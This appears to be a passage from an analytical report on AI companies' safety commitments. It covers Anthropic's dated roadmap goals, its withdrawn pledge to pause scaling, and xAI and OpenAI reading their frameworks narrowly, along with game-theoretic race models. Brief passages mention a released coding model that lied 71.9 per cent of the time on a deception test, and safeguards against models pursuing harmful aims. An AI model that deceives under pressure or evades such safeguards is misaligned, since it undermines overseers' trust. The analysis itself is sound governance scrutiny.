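Anthropic's record is easier to check because its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (Anthropic, 2026) gives most goals a target date and logs every change. Anthropic began the roadmap in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety framework and replaced some commitments with goals. By October 19, 2026, it had closed five of the eight original goals. One of the five, starting some ambitious security projects, had led to two more dated goals, which Anthropic had also closed.

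| Goal | First target date | Stated confidence | Changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | High | None | Done by April 2, with two projects |
| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | High | None | Done March 29; no dated goal followed |
| Study a highly secure working environment (first phase) | May 15, 2026 | None given | Moved to September 30 | Finished in part by September 30 |
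| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | None given | Aim restated more broadly at the end | Done by September 30 |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | None given | None | Done by July 8 |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Wording clarified in July | Retired October 19; some work less extensive than intended |
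| Automate red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | None | Done October 6, 2026 |

Anthropic did best at red-teaming, which means trying to break its own safeguards. It had warned that this was a research problem and that progress might be hard to predict, but it finished 87 days early. Anthropic compared its automated system with the outsiders in its bounty programme, using eight questions and three generations of the filters that protect its models. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. The goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison Anthropic describes used only its filters against biological weapons.

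The secure-environment study was meant to find out how Anthropic's staff could work under extreme precautions, such as networks cut off from the outside world, and how much those precautions would slow them down. Anthropic set the goal on April 2 with a target of May 15. Ten days before that date, it moved the target to September 30 because it wanted the same people to work on a broad security upgrade, which it thought would do more good. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two.

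By October Anthropic had become more hopeful. It had built prototype environments, measured the loss of productivity, listed the controls it needed and planned to isolate some of the systems that run its models. It had chosen to focus on other work rather than physical security. Anthropic believes it "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. The first phase had required only an inventory and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, so the prototypes went beyond what the company had promised, but it left out part of the wider project.

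The data-retention report concerned how long to keep records of customers' use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The records help detect misuse, but many customers want their data deleted. Anthropic finished the report three days early and then had six weeks to publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. On May 5 it announced that it wouldn't, saying that it was already undertaking a major project on the subject and that other internal processes would provide enough pressure to finish it. Outsiders now have no date by which to judge the project. The announcement satisfied the goal's detailed terms, though the summary had said simply that Anthropic would set new goals based on the report.

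The constitution is Anthropic's public statement of how Claude should behave. This goal included regularly checking training data for conflicts with the constitution. Anthropic ran the check but stopped doing it routinely because it found nothing that other reviews weren't already catching, which seems a sensible reason. Anthropic had also promised to test its methods of assessing Claude thoroughly, probably by trying them on models deliberately trained to misbehave. It tested them less extensively than it had intended and didn't explain why. Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the target date while it considers which alignment goals would be most useful. It kept only a plan to update the public constitution within 90 days of using a model trained on a new version.

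### Counting the results

Anthropic clearly finished three of the seven closed goals by their first target dates. It may also have met the dates for two others, but it says only that it had started the security projects by April 2, one day after the target, and finished the policy proposals by July 8, one week after the target. Three to five goals were therefore on time, or 43 to 71 per cent. Anthropic moved one goal (14 per cent) to a later date and retired another. It did less than it had planned on both, so in practice it narrowed two of the seven goals (29 per cent).

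The count slightly overstates Anthropic's success. Three of the original goals had a target date of January 1, 2027, but the table includes only red-teaming, which Anthropic finished early. It leaves out two harder goals that Anthropic was still working on in October: a system to investigate attacks automatically and close monitoring of all its important AI development. A fairer count includes only the six goals whose first target dates had passed by October 19. Anthropic clearly met two of those dates and may have met two more, which is 33 to 67 per cent.

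Seven goals are also far too few for a reliable rate. If they were a random sample from a large number of similar goals, and five of the seven were on time, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true on-time rate would be about 29 to 96 per cent. But they all come from one company over eight months, and that company publishes more about its goals than most, so they are not a random sample.

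Anthropic also chooses its goals and grades its own results. Its employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see an unredacted version, so insiders could object to a false claim, but outsiders have to trust phrases like "broadly achieved". The two goals with the highest stated confidence were to write a report and to start some projects, which a competent company should be able to do in six weeks. A newer goal is almost impossible to miss, because it commits Anthropic to publishing, by January 15, 2027, either a policy proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review of the policy behind the Roadmap, thezvi found little that seemed likely to bind the company, which can change the contents at any time, but counted keeping up the Roadmap among the soft commitments that matter most.

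Anthropic does at least appear to have kept the log honestly. All three original goals still open in October had the same target dates in an earlier copy of the Roadmap, which lists the goals as of May 5 (Anthropic, 2026). The only discrepancy was a typing error that had made the deadline for the secure-environment study look 15 days earlier than it was, and Anthropic logged the correction in July. Not every change made a goal easier. In October, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres and the security of its platforms to its broad security upgrade without moving the July 2027 deadline.

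The revisions give mixed evidence of deliberate overpromising. Anthropic postponed a deadline ten days before it fell due, which looks like a company benefiting from a promise and then putting off the work. But it moved the staff to another security goal rather than to a product, and it finished most of the study by the new date. An honest planner who had been too optimistic in April would have done much the same. The missing goal on data retention is harder to judge, because the work may be moving as fast as it would have with a public deadline.

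### How well the same leaders forecast AI

If AI company leaders are optimists by temperament, they should also overestimate how fast AI will improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events), AI experts and the general public had mostly underestimated progress. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. By Todd's rule of thumb, something they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

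Forecasts that underestimated AI progress were often wrong by a wide margin. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher thought that AI would not solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had expected models to score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

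Epoch AI, a research group, checked a set of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median was close to the actual result on most tests. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, against an actual 40.7, but the median for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI was improving at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. They later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

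The best-known forecast by a company leader fits Todd's rule. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this was probably untrue even within Anthropic. By March 2026, according to Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), AI may well have been writing at least 90 per cent of all new lines of code. The blog had saved the prediction for a year, expecting it to be wrong. Its estimate is an impression rather than a measurement, but if it is right, Amodei's forecast came true between one and six months after the end of his range.

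The leaders' error isn't especially small as a forecast of time, though Todd calls it small because everyone else erred so far in the other direction. An event that takes 18 months instead of six takes three times as long as predicted. Students in the planning-fallacy experiments took about 1.8 times as long as they had predicted to finish academic work, which is near the middle of Todd's range. The leaders' AI forecasts are therefore compatible with ordinary human optimism, with little sign of anything beyond it.

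### Do safety goals fare worse?

The ratio of actual to planned time gives a rough way to compare the goals. The table includes the Anthropic goals whose dates are exact enough to calculate this ratio, and the deadline that xAI set itself after missing the one agreed at Seoul.

| Forecast | Planned | Actual | Actual divided by planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated red-teaming (Anthropic) | 316 days | 229 days | 0.7 |
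| Data-retention report (Anthropic) | 41 days | 38 days | 0.9 |
| Prototype for checking outputs (Anthropic) | 181 days | up to 181 days | up to 1.0 |
| Safety framework, second deadline (xAI) | 89 days | 191 days | 2.1 |
| Secure-environment study (Anthropic) | 43 days | 181 days, finished in part | 4.2 |
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | up to 6 months | 7 to 12 months | 1.2 to 2 |
| Company leaders' AI forecasts (Todd's rule) | 6 months | 6 to 18 months | 1 to 3 |

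On this evidence, safety goals with dates don't run later than the leaders' forecasts of AI. Three of the five finished on time, and only the secure-environment study ran later than Todd's range allows. The comparison favours safety goals, though, because a company chooses them partly for being achievable and can put more people on one that is slipping. Assigning more staff would not ensure that a forecast came true, such as AI writing 90 per cent of code by a given date.

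The table omits OpenAI's compute pledge because the team never received the promised share, so the delay can't be measured. The pledge matters most for the comparison with bidding because it was by far the most expensive promise. Farrow and Marantz put its potential value at more than a billion dollars. Anthropic's completed goals mostly needed the time of a few teams, and a report on data retention takes no resources from a product launch. The promises that failed worst were therefore those that competed with the company's other work. Both the compute pledge and the secure-environment study did, although the study lost its staff to another safety project.

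A pure "delusion" explanation does not fit this pattern well. If optimism were the whole cause, executives who predicted AI progress to within a factor of three should have predicted their own spending about as accurately. On most readings, OpenAI's spending fell short of its promise by more than a factor of three. Something else must account for the difference. Leaders may have changed their priorities, or they may never have meant to keep the promise.

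A defender of the "delusion" explanation has two good replies. First, executives might judge the world's progress well and their own projects badly, since the planning fallacy is mainly an error about one's own work. A forecast that AI will write most code can come true through any company's efforts, while a promise to fund a particular team depends on the company that made it. Second, developers see new test results for their models every few weeks and hear from customers when a model disappoints, but they have had far less practice at estimating how much compute a safety team will receive over four years.

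Capability forecasts also have a commercial motive, because a company is more likely to attract investors if it says its products will soon do most of the world's programming. If that motive inflated every forecast, Todd should have found larger errors. The forecasts may be fairly accurate because companies spend whatever is needed to make them come true. A developer that gave a safety goal the same priority might forecast it just as well. The accuracy of its safety promises would then depend more on how much it spent on meeting them than on the psychology of the people who made them.

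How much a delay to safety work matters depends on when the AI systems it is meant for arrive. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI that matched Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* doubted that forecast. In its Roadmap, Anthropic similarly thinks that AI could fully automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its safety goals by then. A five-month delay to a security study matters little if such systems arrive a year late, as Todd's rule allows, but if they arrive on time, Anthropic will need its remaining safeguards by the dates it promised.

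## Promises to pause that were withdrawn or narrowed

A developer whose safeguards are late can still avoid the danger by holding back the model that needs them. Anthropic promised to do this in September 2023 and withdrew the promise in February 2026. Anthropic publishes each version of its policy and lists the changes, so the history is easy to follow.

### From the pledge of 2023 to the rewrite of 2026

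In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its models at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. These safeguards included security good enough that hackers and terrorist groups would be unlikely to steal the model. Anthropic did not define ASL-4, the level for still more capable models, but promised to do so by the time its models reached ASL-3.

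Under this scheme, Anthropic pledged that if its models improved faster than its safeguards, it would stop training more capable ones, or delay their release, until the safeguards caught up. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the pledge "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own policy, which it said it was adopting "unilaterally".

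| Version | If safeguards fall behind | If rivals have weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic will "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | It may loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe |
| Version 2.2, May 2025 | "We will pause training" until the required security is in place | It "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival crosses a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
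| Version 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards, with no general pledge to pause | It recommends stronger safeguards to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Version 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" | As in version 3.0 |

Anthropic widened the exception for rivals long before it dropped the pledge. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace the wider wording to the second version of the policy, from October 2024. That version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was less careful, even without a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic promised that if it used the exception, it would admit how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to regulate them.

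The October 2024 version also loosened Anthropic's testing commitments. It extended the promised interval between tests of its models from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of updates that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that the shorter interval led to rushed work. Anthropic also dropped a fixed safety margin between the point at which its tests would trigger a warning and the point of real danger, because it couldn't yet measure the margin with confidence.

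In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, so it would instead review its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In its log, Anthropic called that month's changes "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced, although the policy's list of changes includes both. In May, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of having released a risky model without meeting requirements it had once promised to meet. The charge is partly right. Anthropic had by then described some capabilities beyond ASL-3, such as substantially helping a state's weapons programme, but it had not specified the ASL-4 safeguards. Whether that broke the promise depends on which passage of the 2023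 policy one reads, since Anthropic promised in one place to define ASL-4 and in others only to define its capabilities and tests.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insider threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but it now excluded any employee who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from someone bypassing the safeguards than from someone stealing the model. About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, without being certain that the model needed this protection.

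Version 3.0 left those safeguards in place but changed the treatment of future ones. Most importantly, Anthropic moved protection against theft by states from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them, whereas it now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. In return, it began to publish Risk Reports and its Roadmap of dated goals.

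### Anthropic's reasons, and what it knew in 2023

Anthropic (2026) reviewed the old version of its policy when it announced the new one. It counted as successes that the policy had led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. Its reasons for dropping the pledge concerned its tests, its safeguards, its rivals and governments.

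The test results had become ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Anthropic had written in 2023 of "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of testing for misuse, so it knew the tests would be difficult, though it says it did not expect thresholds to be this ambiguous. The ambiguity alone did not make the pledge impossible to keep, because Anthropic's rule was to treat a doubtful model as if it had crossed the threshold, as it had done with Claude Opus 4. The ambiguity mattered more to Anthropic's hope of persuading others, since an unclear result is a weak argument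 for asking a whole industry to stop.

Anthropic also argued that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and probably requiring help from the national security community. This was largely foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic's sketch of ASL-4 included security beyond that of the best technology companies, which it expected to take new research and several years of planning. In its 2026 review, Anthropic says it recognised from the start that some later safeguards would "likely be difficult or impossible for Anthropic to accomplish unilaterally".

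If that recollection is accurate, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause at a point where it expected to need a pause, unless governments had stepped in by then. It did not say so when it made the pledge. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". It may have been thinking mainly of ASL-3, the only higher level it had specified, but it did not limit the statement to that level.

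Anthropic wrote in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Anthropic had already expected competition when it wrote its 2023 policy. In a footnote on how to measure a model's risk, it refused to take other companies' models into account. Even if rivals' models pose dangers, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", in a passage quoted by Model Republic. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful developers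 take over, "has not yet arisen".

Slow government action is the development most likely to have surprised Anthropic. In 2023 the British government was recommending policies like Anthropic's, and a company could reasonably hope that voluntary pledges would soon become law. California, New York and the European Union did begin to require safety frameworks, in a weaker form than the pledges, but by 2026 the US federal government cared more about competitiveness. "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point," wrote Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Still, nobody in 2023 could be sure that governments would act, and Anthropic could have made the less impressive but more accurate promise to pause only if they did.

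### The argument over the decision

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had helped develop the original idea before he joined Anthropic. He now thinks specific, binding commitments were a mistake because nobody knew enough about the future to choose them well. They might bind a company to something expensive that did little for safety. He also argues that demanding too much can do harm when there isn't broad political support for slowing AI down.

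Under the old policy, Anthropic would have faced a ruinous slowdown if it had concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky says this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities, Model Republic reports. He does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result. But when a penalty depends on a company's own measurements, the company has a reason to measure badly, and that reason grows with the penalty.

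This is a good argument against the old policy, but version 3.0 was not the only way to respond to it. Anthropic removed the pressure by removing the pause, but it could instead have let somebody else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic objected that no well-established organisations existed to carry out even the broader outside review of its risk reports. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could help create such organisations by promising to work with them.

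Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI but were writing in a personal capacity, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the pledge and actually paused, which by its own reasoning would have let less careful developers take the lead. It could have kept the pledge until the last moment and then used the exception for rivals, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the last option because they had never thought a pause likely, and they think it better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a commitment nobody will honour.

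They have serious reservations, however. They think that without the pledge Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting the danger in a Risk Report will cause much less alarm than breaking a promise to pause. Other companies may weaken their own commitments without publishing anything in exchange. They add that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. They also suggest promises it could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as a minimum budget or number of staff for the goals in its Roadmap. Such a promise would burden Anthropic far less than a pause and be much easier to check, so it is hard to explain by competition why Anthropic didn't make one.

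Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change early was better than quietly breaking the pledge later, but he objects that people had relied on the pledge. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted it could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them in advance. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

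Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it "can and likely will" amend the rules for testing, like the rest of the policy, and its supporters can cite this in its defense. But it had also written that it expected most updates to be incremental. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, accepts much of the criticism. In a reply to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Mowshowitz, Thomas wrote that many employees had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He thought this showed "pretty poor judgement" and counted himself among those at fault. He also agreed that the policy had played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety.

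### Optimism, a cheap promise or a sensible change

Much of this record fits honest optimism. In 2023 Anthropic expected ASL-3 to become relevant "in the next year or two", and it activated the safeguards 20 months later. Its forecast for the nearer part of its promise was good, and it did the work, although it had slightly loosened the security standard just before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, could recall only one partial exception to his claim that no company had kept a promise to do something expensive for safety when the time came to do it, and the ASL-3 safeguards look like another. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the policy would one day force Anthropic to pause, which suggests that at least one senior employee took the pledge seriously.

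Anthropic took a long time to admit its doubts, which counts against this reading. According to Thomas, staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Anthropic published two more versions of the old policy that spring, both with the pledge to pause, and withdrew the pledge only thirteen months after the discussion Thomas remembers. Anthropic may not have made a decision by the time of that discussion, since Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only shortly before the announcement. But someone who joined Anthropic in the summer of 2025 because of the pledge would have wanted to know about the discussion.

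A more cynical reading is that the pledge was easy to make because its trigger was far away. If so, we would expect Anthropic to have loosened its commitments whenever a trigger came close, and the dates fit this pattern. Anthropic dropped the promise to define ASL-4 about seven weeks before it activated ASL-3, and narrowed the security standard about a week before the activation. On February 10, 2026, it wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its latest model could replace an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later, it replaced that threshold with a much higher one.

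Crossing the old threshold would not have forced a pause by itself, though. Anthropic already had the security that threshold required, and would also have had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risk from models with harmful goals to an acceptable level. The expensive requirement, security against states, applied to more advanced capabilities, which Anthropic thinks could arrive as soon as early 2027. It therefore gave up the pledge perhaps a year before it might have had to pause. A company that had always meant to benefit from the pledge without accepting its constraints could have waited longer and then used the exception in the pledge's footnote.

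The direction of the changes is somewhat stronger evidence against Anthropic than their timing. The company added danger thresholds in 2024 and 2025, which made its policy stricter on paper. But most of its changes to the safeguards, the testing schedule and the exceptions made the pledge easier to keep. Its rules on disclosure and oversight mostly became stronger over the same period. In April 2026, for example, it allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports, and in July it promised to disclose where it had removed material from them. However, it also reduced the number of employees entitled to see the complete reports. Anthropic thus mostly weakened the commitments that were harder to keep and strengthened the easier ones, as one would expect if competitive pressure determined which promises survived.

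Whether the change was justified is a separate question from whether the promise was honest. Habryka thinks that the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for having promised it. The case for the change depends on the plausible forecasts that rivals and governments would both have ignored a pause. But critics can reply that a leading company would give a far more convincing warning by stopping its own work than by publishing a report, and nobody has tried it.

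Anthropic probably meant the promise when it made it, but its staff probably described it with more confidence than they had reason for. The pledge helped immediately with recruits and critics, while its drawbacks were years away. In the Munich experiment, people who expected to persuade others became sincerely more confident in themselves, and the same could easily happen to employees defending their company's policy. The winner's curse may also have contributed, since Model Republic calls Anthropic's policy the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made. However, one such company is too few to distinguish this effect from ordinary optimism.

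### Rules that stayed in force but did not apply

A developer can also leave a rule unchanged but decide that a particular model falls outside it. The Midas Project, the group behind Model Republic, alleges that xAI and OpenAI have both done this. The details below, including the companies' replies, come from Model Republic.

When xAI finally published its full framework in August 2025, it committed not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they believe under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

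This has some merit, since programmers have less use for a model's opinions than the public does. But the limit was meant to reduce the risk of losing control of a model, and Model Republic argues that this risk is greater for coding models, which often act with little supervision. The timing also makes an honest forecasting error unlikely. xAI released the model a week after publishing the rule, so the model must have been almost finished when the rule was published, and xAI either knew its score or could have found it out. xAI could have written an exemption for coding models into the framework. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent, just within the limit. (Model Republic calls this figure an honesty rate, but it must be the rate of lying if the model passed.) The limit may have made xAI improve its model, or only made it pay attention to the test.

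The OpenAI case is a dispute over what the company's Preparedness Framework requires. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project alleges that under the framework, this rating required safeguards against misalignment, the danger that the model itself might pursue harmful aims. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards". Much later in the report, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

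In its defence, OpenAI said that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had intended these safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear. Even if OpenAI is right about what it intended, the safeguards would depend on detecting an ability that it says it has no robust way to test for. By contrast, Anthropic's policy at the time of Claude Opus 4 required the stronger safeguards when the company could not rule the ability out.

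These disputes are smaller than the one over Anthropic's pledge, but they are more troubling in one way, because the public learned how each company read its rule only after a model was out. Anthropic announced its rule change and gave reasons, so people could object before a model depended on it. No independent body could settle what OpenAI's framework meant before the release.

### Who can object to a revision

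A developer that weakens a promise after gaining recruits and goodwill from it resembles a supplier that renegotiates a contract after winning it. But the buyers in Chang and colleagues' auctions could refuse a new price, even if refusing was expensive, whereas the people who relied on Anthropic's pledge could not refuse the change. The Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to representing outsiders, but Anthropic only has to consult it.

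Employees are in a slightly better position. They can anonymously report that Anthropic is breaking its policy, and the company promises to investigate and to protect them from retaliation. But this covers only breaches of the current policy, and doing less is no longer a breach once the board has approved a weaker version. State laws that require developers to follow their published frameworks do not fill this gap, partly because Anthropic wrote a separate and much thinner framework to comply with California's law.

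Public criticism remains, and Mowshowitz regards it as the only thing that ever enforced the pledge. He objects that Karnofsky treats the angry reaction as one more reason to avoid binding commitments. If companies draw the same lesson, criticism will reduce broken promises mainly because companies will promise less. The remaining promises would at least be more believable, and recruits could choose between employers with better information.

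The revision also differs from most renegotiations because Anthropic could not return what it had already gained. A client who agrees to a smaller building normally expects to pay less for it. Anthropic had received much of the benefit of its original commitment in advance, because staff had joined and critics had held back. It offered Risk Reports and a Roadmap instead, and lost some trust. In a construction contract, the buyer would have had to decide whether that exchange was fair before the work changed.

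## Promises that depend on what rivals do

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, mainly because it expected rivals to carry on. Any company could use that reason as an excuse, but one that sincerely wanted the safeguard could also give up its pledge for that reason.

### Two developers and one safeguard

Suppose two developers each decide whether to keep an expensive safeguard. In each cell of the table, the first number is the developer's payoff and the second is its rival's. Each payoff covers everything that developer cares about, including profit, influence and the safety of the world.

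| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps it | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Developer drops it | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The developer does better by keeping the safeguard if the rival keeps it (4 rather than 3) and by dropping it if the rival drops it (2 rather than 0). In the second case, keeping it would lose the developer customers, and the world would still face an unprotected system. So the developer can sincerely prefer that both companies keep the safeguard and still drop its own. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt.

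The developer's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to keep the safeguard. If that probability is *p*, keeping the safeguard is worth 4*p* on average to the developer, and dropping it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Keeping it is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. If each company puts the probability at 60 per cent, both will drop the safeguard, even though each would prefer that both keep it.

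The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a developer that drops the safeguard alone gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because it takes most of the market. Each developer should then drop the safeguard whatever its rival does, so a matching promise from the rival makes no difference. If instead a developer that keeps the safeguard alone gets 3 rather than 0, it should keep the safeguard whatever the rival does. Amodei's "Race to the Top" amounts to a claim that recruits and customers raise the payoff for keeping the safeguard alone in this way.

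A rival can't tell from a developer's announcements which game the developer is playing. In the original table, a developer that plans to drop its safeguard gets 3 if the rival keeps its own and only 2 if the rival doesn't, so it gains by promising to keep the safeguard. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. A promise to match a rival is informative only if breaking it would hurt the developer or the rival can check whether the developer keeps it.

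### A race with a lead to protect

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which several teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works safely instead of causing a disaster for everyone.

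A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and *e* is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, the runner-up could overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.1, and would do so because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore chooses a level no higher than 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*n* × *e*), again up to 1.

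The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The risk rises with more teams and more enmity between them. It also rises when teams have more information, because teams that can see the race is close give up nearly all their precautions. The risk falls when winning depends more on skill and less on skipping precautions.

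In this simplified model, one team wins everything, the race happens once, and nobody can make promises, inspect a rival or pass a law. Real developers share a market and release new AI systems every few months. But the model shows why a company might tie its caution to the size of its lead, as Anthropic has done.

### The clauses now in force

A competitor-contingent commitment is a safety promise whose force depends on what rival developers do. Anthropic lists three such commitments in an appendix to version 3.4 of its policy.

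| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model or will very soon, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
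| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for the same cost or effort or less | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay anything |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress is twice as fast as in the fastest long stretch before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. That point may be near. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). But Anthropic's test concerns capabilities in general,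 so METR's estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic has met it.

The first clause closely resembles the race model, because Anthropic promises caution only while it has a lead. The second fits the assurance game, because Anthropic promises to be careful if everyone else is. Neither clause applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic feared that situation when it dropped its pledge, and it may be the most likely. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

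The second clause is also less likely to apply the more rivals there are. If three rivals each independently had a 70 per cent chance of having strong safety measures, there would be only a 34 per cent chance that all three had them. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about companies that keep much of their work secret. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

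A promise with such a narrow trigger commits a developer to little, but recruits can at least read the conditions before they join. Anthropic has also made it harder for itself to use rivals as an excuse. If the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic relies on that argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must also describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

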